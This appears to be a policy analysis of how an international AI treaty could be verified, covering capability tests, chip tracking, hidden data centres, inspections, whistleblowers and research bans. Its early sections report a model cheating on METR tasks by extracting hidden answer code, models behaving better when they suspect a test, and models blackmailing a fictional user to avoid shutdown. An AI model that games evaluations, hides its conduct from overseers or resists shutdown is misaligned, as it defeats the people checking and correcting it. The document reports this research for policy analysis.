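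Deciding what counts as a success is also difficult. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways.

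| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would comply under METR's standard scoring rule, which counts cheating as failure, but would exceed the limit under either of the other two rules. Parties would need to agree on the scoring rule beforehand, and preferably repair the faulty tasks and repeat the test. They would also need harder tasks, since only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

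METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That seems reasonable, but a rival government would not have to accept it. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the text. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. However, it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

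A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, describes tests that gave models an opportunity to break rules secretly. During a reinforcement learning run meant to improve one model's capabilities, the share of cases in which its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from about 2% to about 20%. Some models also broke the rules less often when the researchers edited their reasoning to suggest a test, and more often when the edits suggested a real situation.

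The true level of awareness may be higher, because a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the problem to malware that stays inactive until it has left the analyst's test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models behaved much better, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

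Tests of a model's behaviour are also harder to interpret than tests of its abilities. A 2025 report by AISI criticised many of them for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In a well-known experiment by Anthropic, models blackmailed a fictional user who planned to shut them down, but the researchers had deliberately closed off the other options. Aengus Lynch, its lead author, defended such demonstrations as a way to educate people about the risks. They are useful for that, but a state accused of building a dangerous model on such evidence could easily reply that the test left the model no other option. Limits on models' abilities, tested with agreed methods, would be easier to defend than limits on their behaviour.

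### Capability or computation

Despite these problems, there is a good argument for limiting capability. A limit on help with biological weapons would apply whether a model got its ability from a huge training run, from another model's outputs or from heavy inference. Unlike a computation cap, it would not become looser as training methods improved.

One objection is that developers can only test a model after they have made it. If it exceeds the limit, they can delete it, but someone may already have copied it. Testing at checkpoints during training reduces this risk because evaluators can stop a run while the model is still short of the limit. Developers could also keep every new model in a sealed facility until it passes the tests. Neither measure rules out a sudden jump in ability between two checkpoints, so the parties would need a wide safety margin.

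A failed test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, and this problem is hard to solve. Repeating the test helps. If a model fails 300 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 1%, although 300 attempts at a long network attack would be expensive. Repetition does not help if the model fails on purpose, or if the evaluators have missed the instructions that would make it succeed. Letting experts from rival governments test the model would help to find those instructions, since they would have a strong reason to search thoroughly.

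According to the UN brief, outsiders should be able to verify, now or soon, that a developer has followed an agreed safety testing procedure, but methods for examining a model's inner workings are not good enough to prove its properties to another party. For now, then, a treaty should treat a test that reveals a forbidden ability as a good reason to stop a project, but a test that reveals none as a poor reason to lift a cap on computation.

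Military models may be the biggest obstacle, because few governments would let foreign testers use them. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons, even though both missiles had the same first stage. Help Net Security points out that a model gives off no comparable signal, and that a military model can look the same as a civilian one. The UN brief suggests data centres that the parties build and guard jointly, and software that tests a model without showing either side the other's secrets, but says this software is unlikely to be secure against every state.

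If governments refused even that, the parties could still count the computation used for military AI, which Help Net Security recommends as a starting point. They could then apply the computation cap to military training runs without testing the finished models, but this would not cover dangerous models trained below the cap. If military projects were exempt from the cap as well, a government could move its most dangerous work into its defence ministry.

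## Looking for undeclared sites and forbidden research

When the Gulf War began in January 1991, Iraq was in good standing with the IAEA. Inspectors had visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. They had no right to inspect the neighbouring buildings, where Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council let inspectors go almost anywhere in Iraq. Iraq at first denied having a uranium enrichment programme. In June 1991, a defector's account and satellite images led inspectors to a military site near Fallujah, where they photographed trucks leaving with parts of enrichment machines while soldiers fired warning shots. In early July, Iraq admitted to three enrichment efforts.

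The inspections before the war had met the requirements of the safeguards agreement. The Additional Protocol of 1997 lets inspectors enter undeclared buildings at nuclear sites and take swabs that can detect traces of uranium. According to Scher and colleagues, 144 states had accepted such access by June 2025. But the protocol is voluntary, so a state that wants to hide something can decline it.

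Under an AI treaty, power meters, network taps and recomputation would work only at data centres that inspectors know about. Inspectors can finish counting the chips at every declared site, but they cannot be sure when a search for undeclared sites is complete. If they find nothing, there may be nothing to find, or they may have looked in the wrong places.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the supervision of known chips or the tracking of new ones does. If better methods reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, supervision and tracking become more expensive, but they still start from chips already on record. Searchers, by contrast, would have to find smaller sites among a growing number of buildings that look the same.

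### What is visible from outside

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites with Scher and colleagues' judgements of how easy those sites would be to find. The times assume that each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as in earlier examples.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to the MIRI draft's ban threshold | Outward signs | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
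| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 hours | Large power lines, substation, extensive cooling equipment | Easy |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 28 hours | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Unclear |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 116 days | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Quite difficult below this size |

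Cooling equipment is the best clue to an undeclared site in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but must remove 10 megawatts of heat. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Cooling doesn't reveal a site with 100 H100-equivalents, because it uses the same kind of packaged air conditioning as 43% of American commercial buildings.

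Infrared images can help identify data centres, since one in constant use may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night. Scher and Thiergart also mention ground sensors that can detect underground construction. But they warn that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may confuse data centres with other industrial buildings.

The only independent test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite supports the table's dividing line at about 10 megawatts. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish the smallest size that can be detected, and intelligence agencies presumably have better images and more analysts. The test is also weak evidence about sites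 that somebody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they do not rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000.

Satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment, so whether they can spot a site depends on how much power it uses. Koopmanschap and Barten allow one kilowatt per H100, so a 10-megawatt site would hold 10,000 of them. At Harrow Point's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it would hold only about 6,600. But newer chips do more work for each unit of electricity. If they did three times as much per unit as an H100, a site just small enough to escape notice could hold 30,000 H100-equivalents by Koopmanschap and Barten's measure.

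Even the more favourable figure is far too large for the MIRI draft, which limits clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. The sites Clymer's program could find reliably are more than 600 times that size. Satellites would be more useful under a treaty that allowed large training runs and tried to prevent only a secret project at the frontier.

### Electricity, purchases and public records

Electricity records show a data centre as a high load that hardly changes between day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters, chip factories and paper mills have similar loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Inspectors can visit unusual consumers, and Scher and colleagues propose sending them to smelters and desalination plants to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

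The number of visits depends heavily on how small a site inspectors are looking for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that in 2023 the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a team of four spent three days at each site, visiting 1,325 sites once would keep about 80 inspectors busy for a year, and visiting 30,000 would take about 1,800. These figures cover only buildings known to be data centres. Millions of ordinary commercial customers each use at least as much electricity as a 100-kilowatt site.

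Purchases leave records as well. A data centre needs transformers, cooling equipment, fibre connections and technicians, in addition to chips, whose sales a treaty body would track anyway. Scher and colleagues expect that even a secret government project will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Bank records could reveal payments for hardware or rented computing time, and a national authority could pose as a buyer to catch illegal sellers. These stings would be much harder to arrange across borders because states regard them as a violation of sovereignty.

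Epoch AI's public records of data centres and chip owners show how much can be learned from such sources without spies or legal powers. Epoch AI has looked only for large facilities, and has found the sites of about 15% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is not very reassuring, because a million H100-equivalents could reach the ban threshold in 17 minutes.

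An owner's name also does not reveal where the chips are or who uses them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that sites below 100 megawatts are less likely to attract reports but could together hold a lot of computing capacity. Epoch AI adds that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal its users, because AI companies sometimes keep their rental agreements secret.

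Scher and colleagues would start with the largest sites. Authorities would aim to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. This order makes sense because most AI chips are in relatively few places. But their draft requires a complete register within 120 days. On this timetable, that first register could omit many clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents even if no state lied.

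If inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips mainly at the start of the treaty, because those chips would wear out and their owners could not replace them. But better training methods would make each surviving chip more useful.

### The right to watch from a distance

States look for hidden sites partly with national technical means (their own satellites, intercepted signals and other remote sensors), which they can use without the other side's permission. Harack considers these useful for learning broadly what another country is doing, such as how much it invests in computing and power, but of limited use for learning what the computers do.

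The American-Soviet agreements of 1972 gave this kind of monitoring a legal basis. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means of verification or impede them through deliberate concealment. The MIRI draft repeats both promises almost word for word. It encourages parties to look for dangerous AI projects in countries outside the treaty, but does not require them to spy. The technical body would receive what governments chose to share and pass everything it held to the United States and China.

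The ban on concealment would need some adjustment for an AI treaty, because data centres have roofs and companies bury cables for ordinary reasons. The 1972 agreement limiting missile launchers did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so ordinary roofs remained legal. An AI treaty could list the features that large sites must leave visible, such as cooling equipment and substations, and require states to explain why any of them have been hidden.

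*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It reports that all ten clauses against interfering with technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, come from bilateral treaties, and concludes that such clauses would be new in a multilateral AI treaty. The count seems too narrow, because the 1996 test-ban treaty also forbids interference with national technical means, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe contains both kinds of clause. Drafters would therefore have multilateral wording to copy.

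Few countries have good reconnaissance satellites, so the others depend on what those countries decide to show them. This can work, as it did in 1993, when the IAEA's board looked at American satellite images of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea before it backed a demand for inspection. But a government that supplies intelligence can choose which suspicions to raise, and it will rarely reveal how it got the information.

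### Three rules for inspecting a suspected site

Checking a suspected site eventually requires inspectors to enter it. The three texts below would all let one state call for an inspection in another, but they differ in who can stop it.

| | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 41 members | 51 members |
| Decision | Every member must agree | Inspection proceeds unless three quarters vote against it within 12 hours | At least 30 members must vote in favour within 96 hours |
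| Access | Within 24 hours of the decision | At the latest 108 hours after inspectors reach the country's entry point | Inspectors arrive within six days of the request |
| Limit | 20 a year in each party's territory | No fixed number | One area of up to 1,000 square kilometres per inspection |
| Status | Proposal | In force since 1997, procedure never used | Not in force |

Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members vote against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. Under the MIRI draft, a single refusal would stop an inspection. The draft's council would begin with the United States and China, so each could block any inspection on its own soil. The inspected state would also have to approve the members of the inspection team.

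A government that used its veto would look guilty, and the other government could respond by leaving the treaty. That threat might be enough to discourage vetoes between two countries that both want the treaty to survive. But leaving is a drastic response to one suspicious warehouse, so smaller suspicions might go unresolved for years. The test-ban rule gives no single state a veto, though an accused state could still block an inspection by persuading 22 members to abstain or vote no. The chemical convention's rule seems the best of the three for finding hidden chips, although it is slow for this purpose.

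Uranium and nerve agents often leave traces that survive a clean-up, but removing servers leaves only an empty room with an unusually good power supply. The MIRI draft therefore sets a shorter deadline for giving inspectors access than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and lets officials watch the site during the wait and search people and vehicles that leave. Its limit of 20 inspections a year is probably enough to investigate a few large sites, but too low for a country where inspectors suspect hundreds of small ones.

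### Why nobody has used the chemical procedure

A strong right to inspect is worth little if governments do not use it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments do not request formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. Votes alone can't explain this, because under the Chemical Weapons Convention that power would need 30 other members to stop an inspection. Governments are more likely deterred by the consequences of making an accusation.

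A government requesting an inspection has to name a place and give grounds for suspicion, which may expose an informant or reveal how good its satellites are. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and makes the accused look innocent. The accused may also request an inspection in return. In October 2021, 45 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention formally questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia responded with questions for them, and no country requested an inspection.

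A demand for inspection can also drive a state out of a treaty. When the IAEA asked in February 1993 to see two waste sites in North Korea, the government refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for challenge inspections may have deterred violations without ever being used, but no one can measure that.

In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for a centre at Uppsala University, proposed a way around governments' reluctance to accuse each other. A permanent network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and readings that operators volunteered. An unusual pattern would trigger an inspection without a government having to request it.

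A rule that applied equally to allies and rivals would make an inspection look less hostile, which would help when the facts are fairly clear but accusing the state is awkward. It would also take the decision to inspect away from the council, so large states might reject it.

Automatic triggers would work less well against a well-hidden site. The suspected state would supply much of the electricity data, and a small site would not stand out in it. A gap in the chip accounts would be a better trigger, since it can appear even if nobody knows where the chips went. But it would not show inspectors where to look, so the trigger could first require the state to explain the gap within days and open its sales and customs records, with a site inspection to follow if these pointed to a site.

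Drafters could also have some inspection sites chosen at random from a list of large electricity users. The Chemical Weapons Convention already selects some industrial plants for routine inspection partly at random, which gives a plant's owner no reason to take offence. Random visits would seldom find a hidden cluster, but they would make inspections normal before a serious suspicion arose. A separate problem is how often automatic alarms would be correct. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of their triggers to later work.

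### People who might tell

A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians, engineers and officials, any of whom could report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images only as a supplement to evidence from people. The size of the project matters a great deal for this kind of evidence, because a larger project involves more people who could report it.

Suppose that each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it within the year is then about 87% for a project of 200 people and 18% for a project of 20. Large projects are therefore risky to keep secret, while a cluster of 100 chips might need only a handful of trusted people. The real chances of a report may be lower, because a government would choose its staff for loyalty.

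The MIRI draft would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including employees, suppliers and officials, as well as relatives put at risk by the report. It would cancel confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports and treat retaliation as a breach of the treaty. States would run confidential reporting channels that allow anonymity and connect to one at the technical body. They would also offer asylum and arrange safe travel for whistleblowers and their families.

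Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear safeguards contain no comparable protection. The case of Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist who revealed in 1992 that his country had been developing a new class of nerve agents, shows why it is needed. The authorities arrested him and tried him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. A government that has broken the treaty is unlikely to protect the person who exposes it, so asylum abroad is probably the most valuable part of the offer. One precedent is a 1949 American law that lets the CIA bring up to 100 people a year into the country, with their immediate families, for reasons of national security or intelligence.

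Money is another incentive. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects from their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A treaty body would need a fund and fixed rewards instead, because a secret state project may never pay a penalty. Scher and colleagues left payments out of their draft, noting that governments may see them as bribing people to betray their country.

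Rewards and asylum also attract false reports. In the years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, told intelligence officers about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States presented his account to the Security Council as fact, and he later admitted he had made it up. Defectors' reports can also be true, though, and in 1991 one defector helped inspectors find a real Iraqi programme. A treaty body should use such reports to decide where to look, and wait for physical evidence before it draws a conclusion.

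Interviews have a similar weakness. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related fields. The person's home government could have an observer in the room to prevent mistreatment, but the observer would also discourage honest answers. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectors in Iraq, reported that his team had asked 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews and none would speak without an Iraqi official present or away from an official building. Iraq turned out to have no active weapons programme by then, so their refusal was poor evidence of guilt.

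Interviewers can learn more by asking several people about ordinary details, such as who ordered equipment or where a colleague went, and comparing their answers. Lie detectors would add little. The CIA and the National Security Agency use them on their staff, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening.

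Embedded auditors avoid some of these problems because they are present before anyone suspects a violation. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research or whose permitted work is hard to distinguish from forbidden work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Auditing research would be harder than inspecting a reactor, since a forbidden idea can develop in a conversation. Auditors can also work only in places that the treaty body knows about.

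### What a research ban would cover

The MIRI draft restricts research on training methods, chip designs and improvements in how factories make AI chips. The restrictions could extend to entirely different approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain. For banned subjects, the draft also prohibits funding, teaching, publishing and hosting, so that a project could not evade the ban by putting its staff in one country and its computers in another.

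Each state would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them where the limits are and punishes violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. This is sensible because somebody working on medical software might well find a method that improves other models too, and would keep quiet if reporting it led to punishment.

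Small experiments are the hardest to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis by Peter Barnett of the methods behind two advanced models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. Eight H100s are half the MIRI draft's cluster limit and could do that much computation in about a day and a half. A researcher could therefore repeat such work without registering any hardware.

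Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips. Inspectors are more likely to detect forbidden research at that stage, since they would already be reviewing the code of larger declared runs and testing the finished models. The ban might therefore be better at slowing the use of new methods than at preventing their discovery.

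*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible measures. Some would suit an established company that generally obeys the law. Its managers could register research plans in advance, and at least five employees from different departments could sign regular statements that no forbidden work was under way. An AI system could screen all the company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the screening system. None of these measures would work on a secret government laboratory, for which the paper relies on intelligence, informants and searches. It suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants.

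### How many people to watch

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in reports on six models or model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese Kimi K2. They then raised the total to account for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish comparable lists. The method is rough because one report may name occasional contributors and another may leave out important staff. The lists also date from 2025 or earlier, and the companies have continued to hire.

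The right number of people to interview depends on who needs to be monitored. David Luan, then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and relevant hardware companies employ around a million. Interviewing 5,000 people once a year is possible, but interviewing 70,000 would require a large bureaucracy, and most of the interviews would be a waste of time.

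States could also give researchers a reason to stay in permitted work. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs after many had lost their salaries. A similar programme for AI would be expensive, because the treaty would put well-paid specialists out of work. But the programme would make monitoring easier, because grant recipients would have to report what they are doing.

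A legal ban would itself discourage most researchers and investors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that total effort might fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. If 5,000 people had been doing the research before the ban, the equivalent of 50 to 500 would continue. They would achieve much less than a company of the same size if they were spread over many countries with few chips, but 500 people in one secret state laboratory could outnumber Luan's core group.

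### When AI systems do the research

All these numbers are based on the assumption that people do the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI systems will do a substantial share of it, and possibly all, by the time any treaty takes effect. A state could then run a forbidden project with very few people. Fewer people could become whistleblowers or be interviewed, and well-known scientists would not suddenly disappear from conferences. In the earlier example, reducing a project from 200 people to 20 cut the chance of a report from 87% to 18%.

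AI systems are easy to copy, and small ones can run on consumer computers. If a model that could do useful AI research became openly available, no agency could find every copy. This is a strong argument for signing a treaty before such models spread, or at least for restricting who can obtain them. Experiments would still need chips, but many useful experiments fit on eight H100s, so the need for chips is only a partial safeguard.

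Automation could make monitoring easier in one respect, because a declared data centre can record everything an AI system does. Recording a human employee that closely would be intolerable and probably illegal. Inspectors could search the AI system's records for forbidden experiments, or a treaty could let the most capable research systems run only in supervised facilities. That would work where companies keep their best models on their own servers, but not for models whose parameters have already leaked.

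### Free inquiry and surveillance

A research ban limits what people may investigate, publish and teach. Many scientists would reject such limits even if they shared the fear of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues agree that research bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that this one is necessary and can be narrow enough to have little effect outside AI.

The United States has restricted research before, with mixed results. A 1946 law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even without government involvement. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law's secrecy rule was constitutional. Officials also used arms export rules to hold back private work on encryption until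 1996, but by then strong encryption had spread around the world. Nuclear secrets were easier to protect because building a bomb also requires rare material. AI methods are more like encryption because anyone with a computer can try a published idea.

More encouragingly, biologists at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on voluntary limits for research that combined genes from different organisms, including a ban on the most dangerous experiments. But they were deciding about their own field, and they relaxed many of the limits within a few years. A ban that might last for decades would be much more demanding for AI researchers.

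The MIRI draft's vagueness strengthens the objection. It bans work that would "significantly" increase general capabilities, and its research division could later move the boundary. A doctoral student could hardly tell in advance whether a cheaper way to train medical models would count. Scher and colleagues propose that the division answer such questions. Drafters could also make its answers binding and set a deadline for them, so that nobody risked prison for work that officials had approved.

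The other main objection is that governments could abuse the surveillance. A government could use its records of AI researchers, their jobs and their interviews against critics, or disguise a political investigation as a search for hidden chips. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater danger of tyranny, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They add that governments already have similar powers.

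The first reply is persuasive to readers who expect superintelligence soon. Those who doubt it would see a definite loss of privacy in return for an uncertain benefit. The second reply is weaker, since the fact that governments already have such powers does not show that they use them well. Limits on who collects the information, how long they keep it and what else they may use it for would matter more than the precedent.

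*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers. That is probably true of systems that work on their own. But inspectors who check how people use a system would have to read what those people ask it, and far more people use AI models than work as AI researchers.

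## How much certainty is enough, and what states must reveal to get it

No combination of satellites, interviews and chip accounting can prove that a state has no secret AI project. Governments therefore need a standard lower than proof, which arms controllers call adequate or effective verification. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the US Senate during its 1988 debate on the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that this meant the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it.

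Under this standard, monitors may miss small breaches, but they fail if they detect a breach too late, however certain they are of it.

### Breakout time

How early is early enough depends on breakout time, the time a party would need, after deciding to break the limits, to reach the forbidden capability. Monitoring is adequate if:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < breakout time

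The IAEA plans its inspections in a similar way. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within a month, because a state could quickly make a bomb from it, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's uranium and centrifuges to lengthen its breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

How much certainty an AI treaty needs depends on which breach the parties most fear. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in three hours, and no government could respond that fast. But larger models already exist, so a run of that size would be alarming mainly as evidence of intent. If the parties most fear a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same data centre would need about 116 days. A ban set far below the dangerous level therefore gives them time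 to respond. They have almost four months if inspectors notice the forbidden run on its first day, but may have less than four weeks if inspectors notice it only at the next quarterly register.

Two events could shorten this time without warning. A new training method that saved as much computation as the transformer did, a factor of about 7, would cut it from 116 days to 16. A leak of a model's weights (its parameters) would remove the training time altogether. The weights of a model with 10¹² parameters take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive, and whoever obtained them would need only enough chips to run the model.

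Capability can also leak more slowly, through distillation. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. China's commerce ministry defended distillation as normal industry practice. A treaty that relied on a long breakout time would therefore need rules on how developers protect their models and a duty to report thefts immediately.

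### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating. Its monitoring system catches cheating 80% of the time, and gives a false alarm about an honest state 5% of the time. In 1,000 such situations, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival cheats | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Rival complies | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

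An alarm is correct in 80 of 125 cases, or 64%. That probability justifies an urgent request for access but hardly an attack on a data centre. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability of cheating rises to about 97%. If the system raises no alarm, the probability that the rival is cheating falls from 10% to 2.3% (20 of 875).

The result depends heavily on how likely a government thought cheating was before monitoring began. A government that put the chance at 1% would raise it to only 14% after the first alarm, while one that started at 90% would still put it at 65% after the system had stayed silent. Two governments can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either making an arithmetic error.

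The 10% is not fixed either, because a rival decides whether to cheat partly based on its chances of being caught. If detection cancels the benefit, then at an 80% detection rate a state can expect to gain from cheating when the benefit is worth more than four times the penalty. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might value the benefit that highly. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that without verification each party also has a reason to assume the other is cheating and to cheat in turn.

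Combining methods helps. If three independent methods each detect half of all cheating, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Methods that share a weakness detect less cheating together than methods that fail independently. Suppose a fifth of cheating happens at undeclared sites, where power meters, network taps and recomputation are all useless. To detect half of all cheating, each method would have to detect 62.5% of the cheating at declared sites. Together, the three would then detect about 95% of the cheating at declared sites, or 76% of all cheating. If all three always failed in the same cases, the second and third would add nothing.

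More methods also produce more false alarms. If each of the three has a 5% false alarm rate, at least one would wrongly flag an honest state 14% of the time. Requiring positive results from two of them would cut this to 0.7%, but would also bring the detection rate back down to 50%.

### Three inspections or seven

After this calculation, a government must still decide whether to accept a 2.3% chance of undetected cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, while the United States wanted seven.

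If there had been 50 doubtful events in a year, one of them a test, visits to three events chosen at random would have had a 6% chance of finding it, and visits to seven a 14% chance. Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events, so the real odds would have been better, but neither three visits nor seven would have come close to certainty. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such visits.

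In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. He argues that an AI treaty would face a worse dispute of the same kind, because solving one verification problem can aggravate another.

Daley's example is an agreement that gives warning but sets no cap. The United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Both could continue development without fearing a surprise. Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, and if the harm from having to catch up in an emergency would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. If a large lead could be decisive, the leader would have no reason to give up the advantage of surprise.

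President Trump appears to hold the second view. In September he rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", Hindustan Times reports. A warning-only agreement requires less restraint than a cap, but a leader with that view would still be hard to persuade.

### How secrecy and doubt feed each other

Daley starts from the fact that giving monitors access reveals more than whether a state is complying. To check the size of a training run, a monitor may need to see chip inventories, connections, network traffic and the work itself. These also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites serve its security agencies and how its best laboratory works. He takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is rare. Missile silos are easier to monitor because they are large,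 stay in one place and have no civilian use. Biological fermenters are harder because they may be making beer, vaccines or weapons, in plants full of unrelated commercial secrets. A large AI cluster is as visible as a silo but has as many uses as a fermenter.

States restrict what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. In 1987, for example, the United States backed away from its demand to inspect any suspected missile site in the Soviet Union. Moscow seemed ready to agree, and Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in American factories and intelligence facilities.

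Better analysis might help inspectors detect a forbidden run from limited data, but the same software can also reveal things the inspected state never meant to disclose. A series of compliance reports might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computers are. The other side can also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI. A cautious government would therefore judge each disclosure by the worst use anyone might ever make of it, and share even less data.

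Domestic opponents of a treaty can use remaining doubt about verification to demand a higher standard. During the test-ban debate, critics pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical it was, so opponents assumed conditions that made cheating easy, while supporters assumed conditions that made it hard. In 2010, Kristensen's *New START Ratification* accused a handful of US senators of using questions about verification to extract billions of dollars for nuclear weapons projects.

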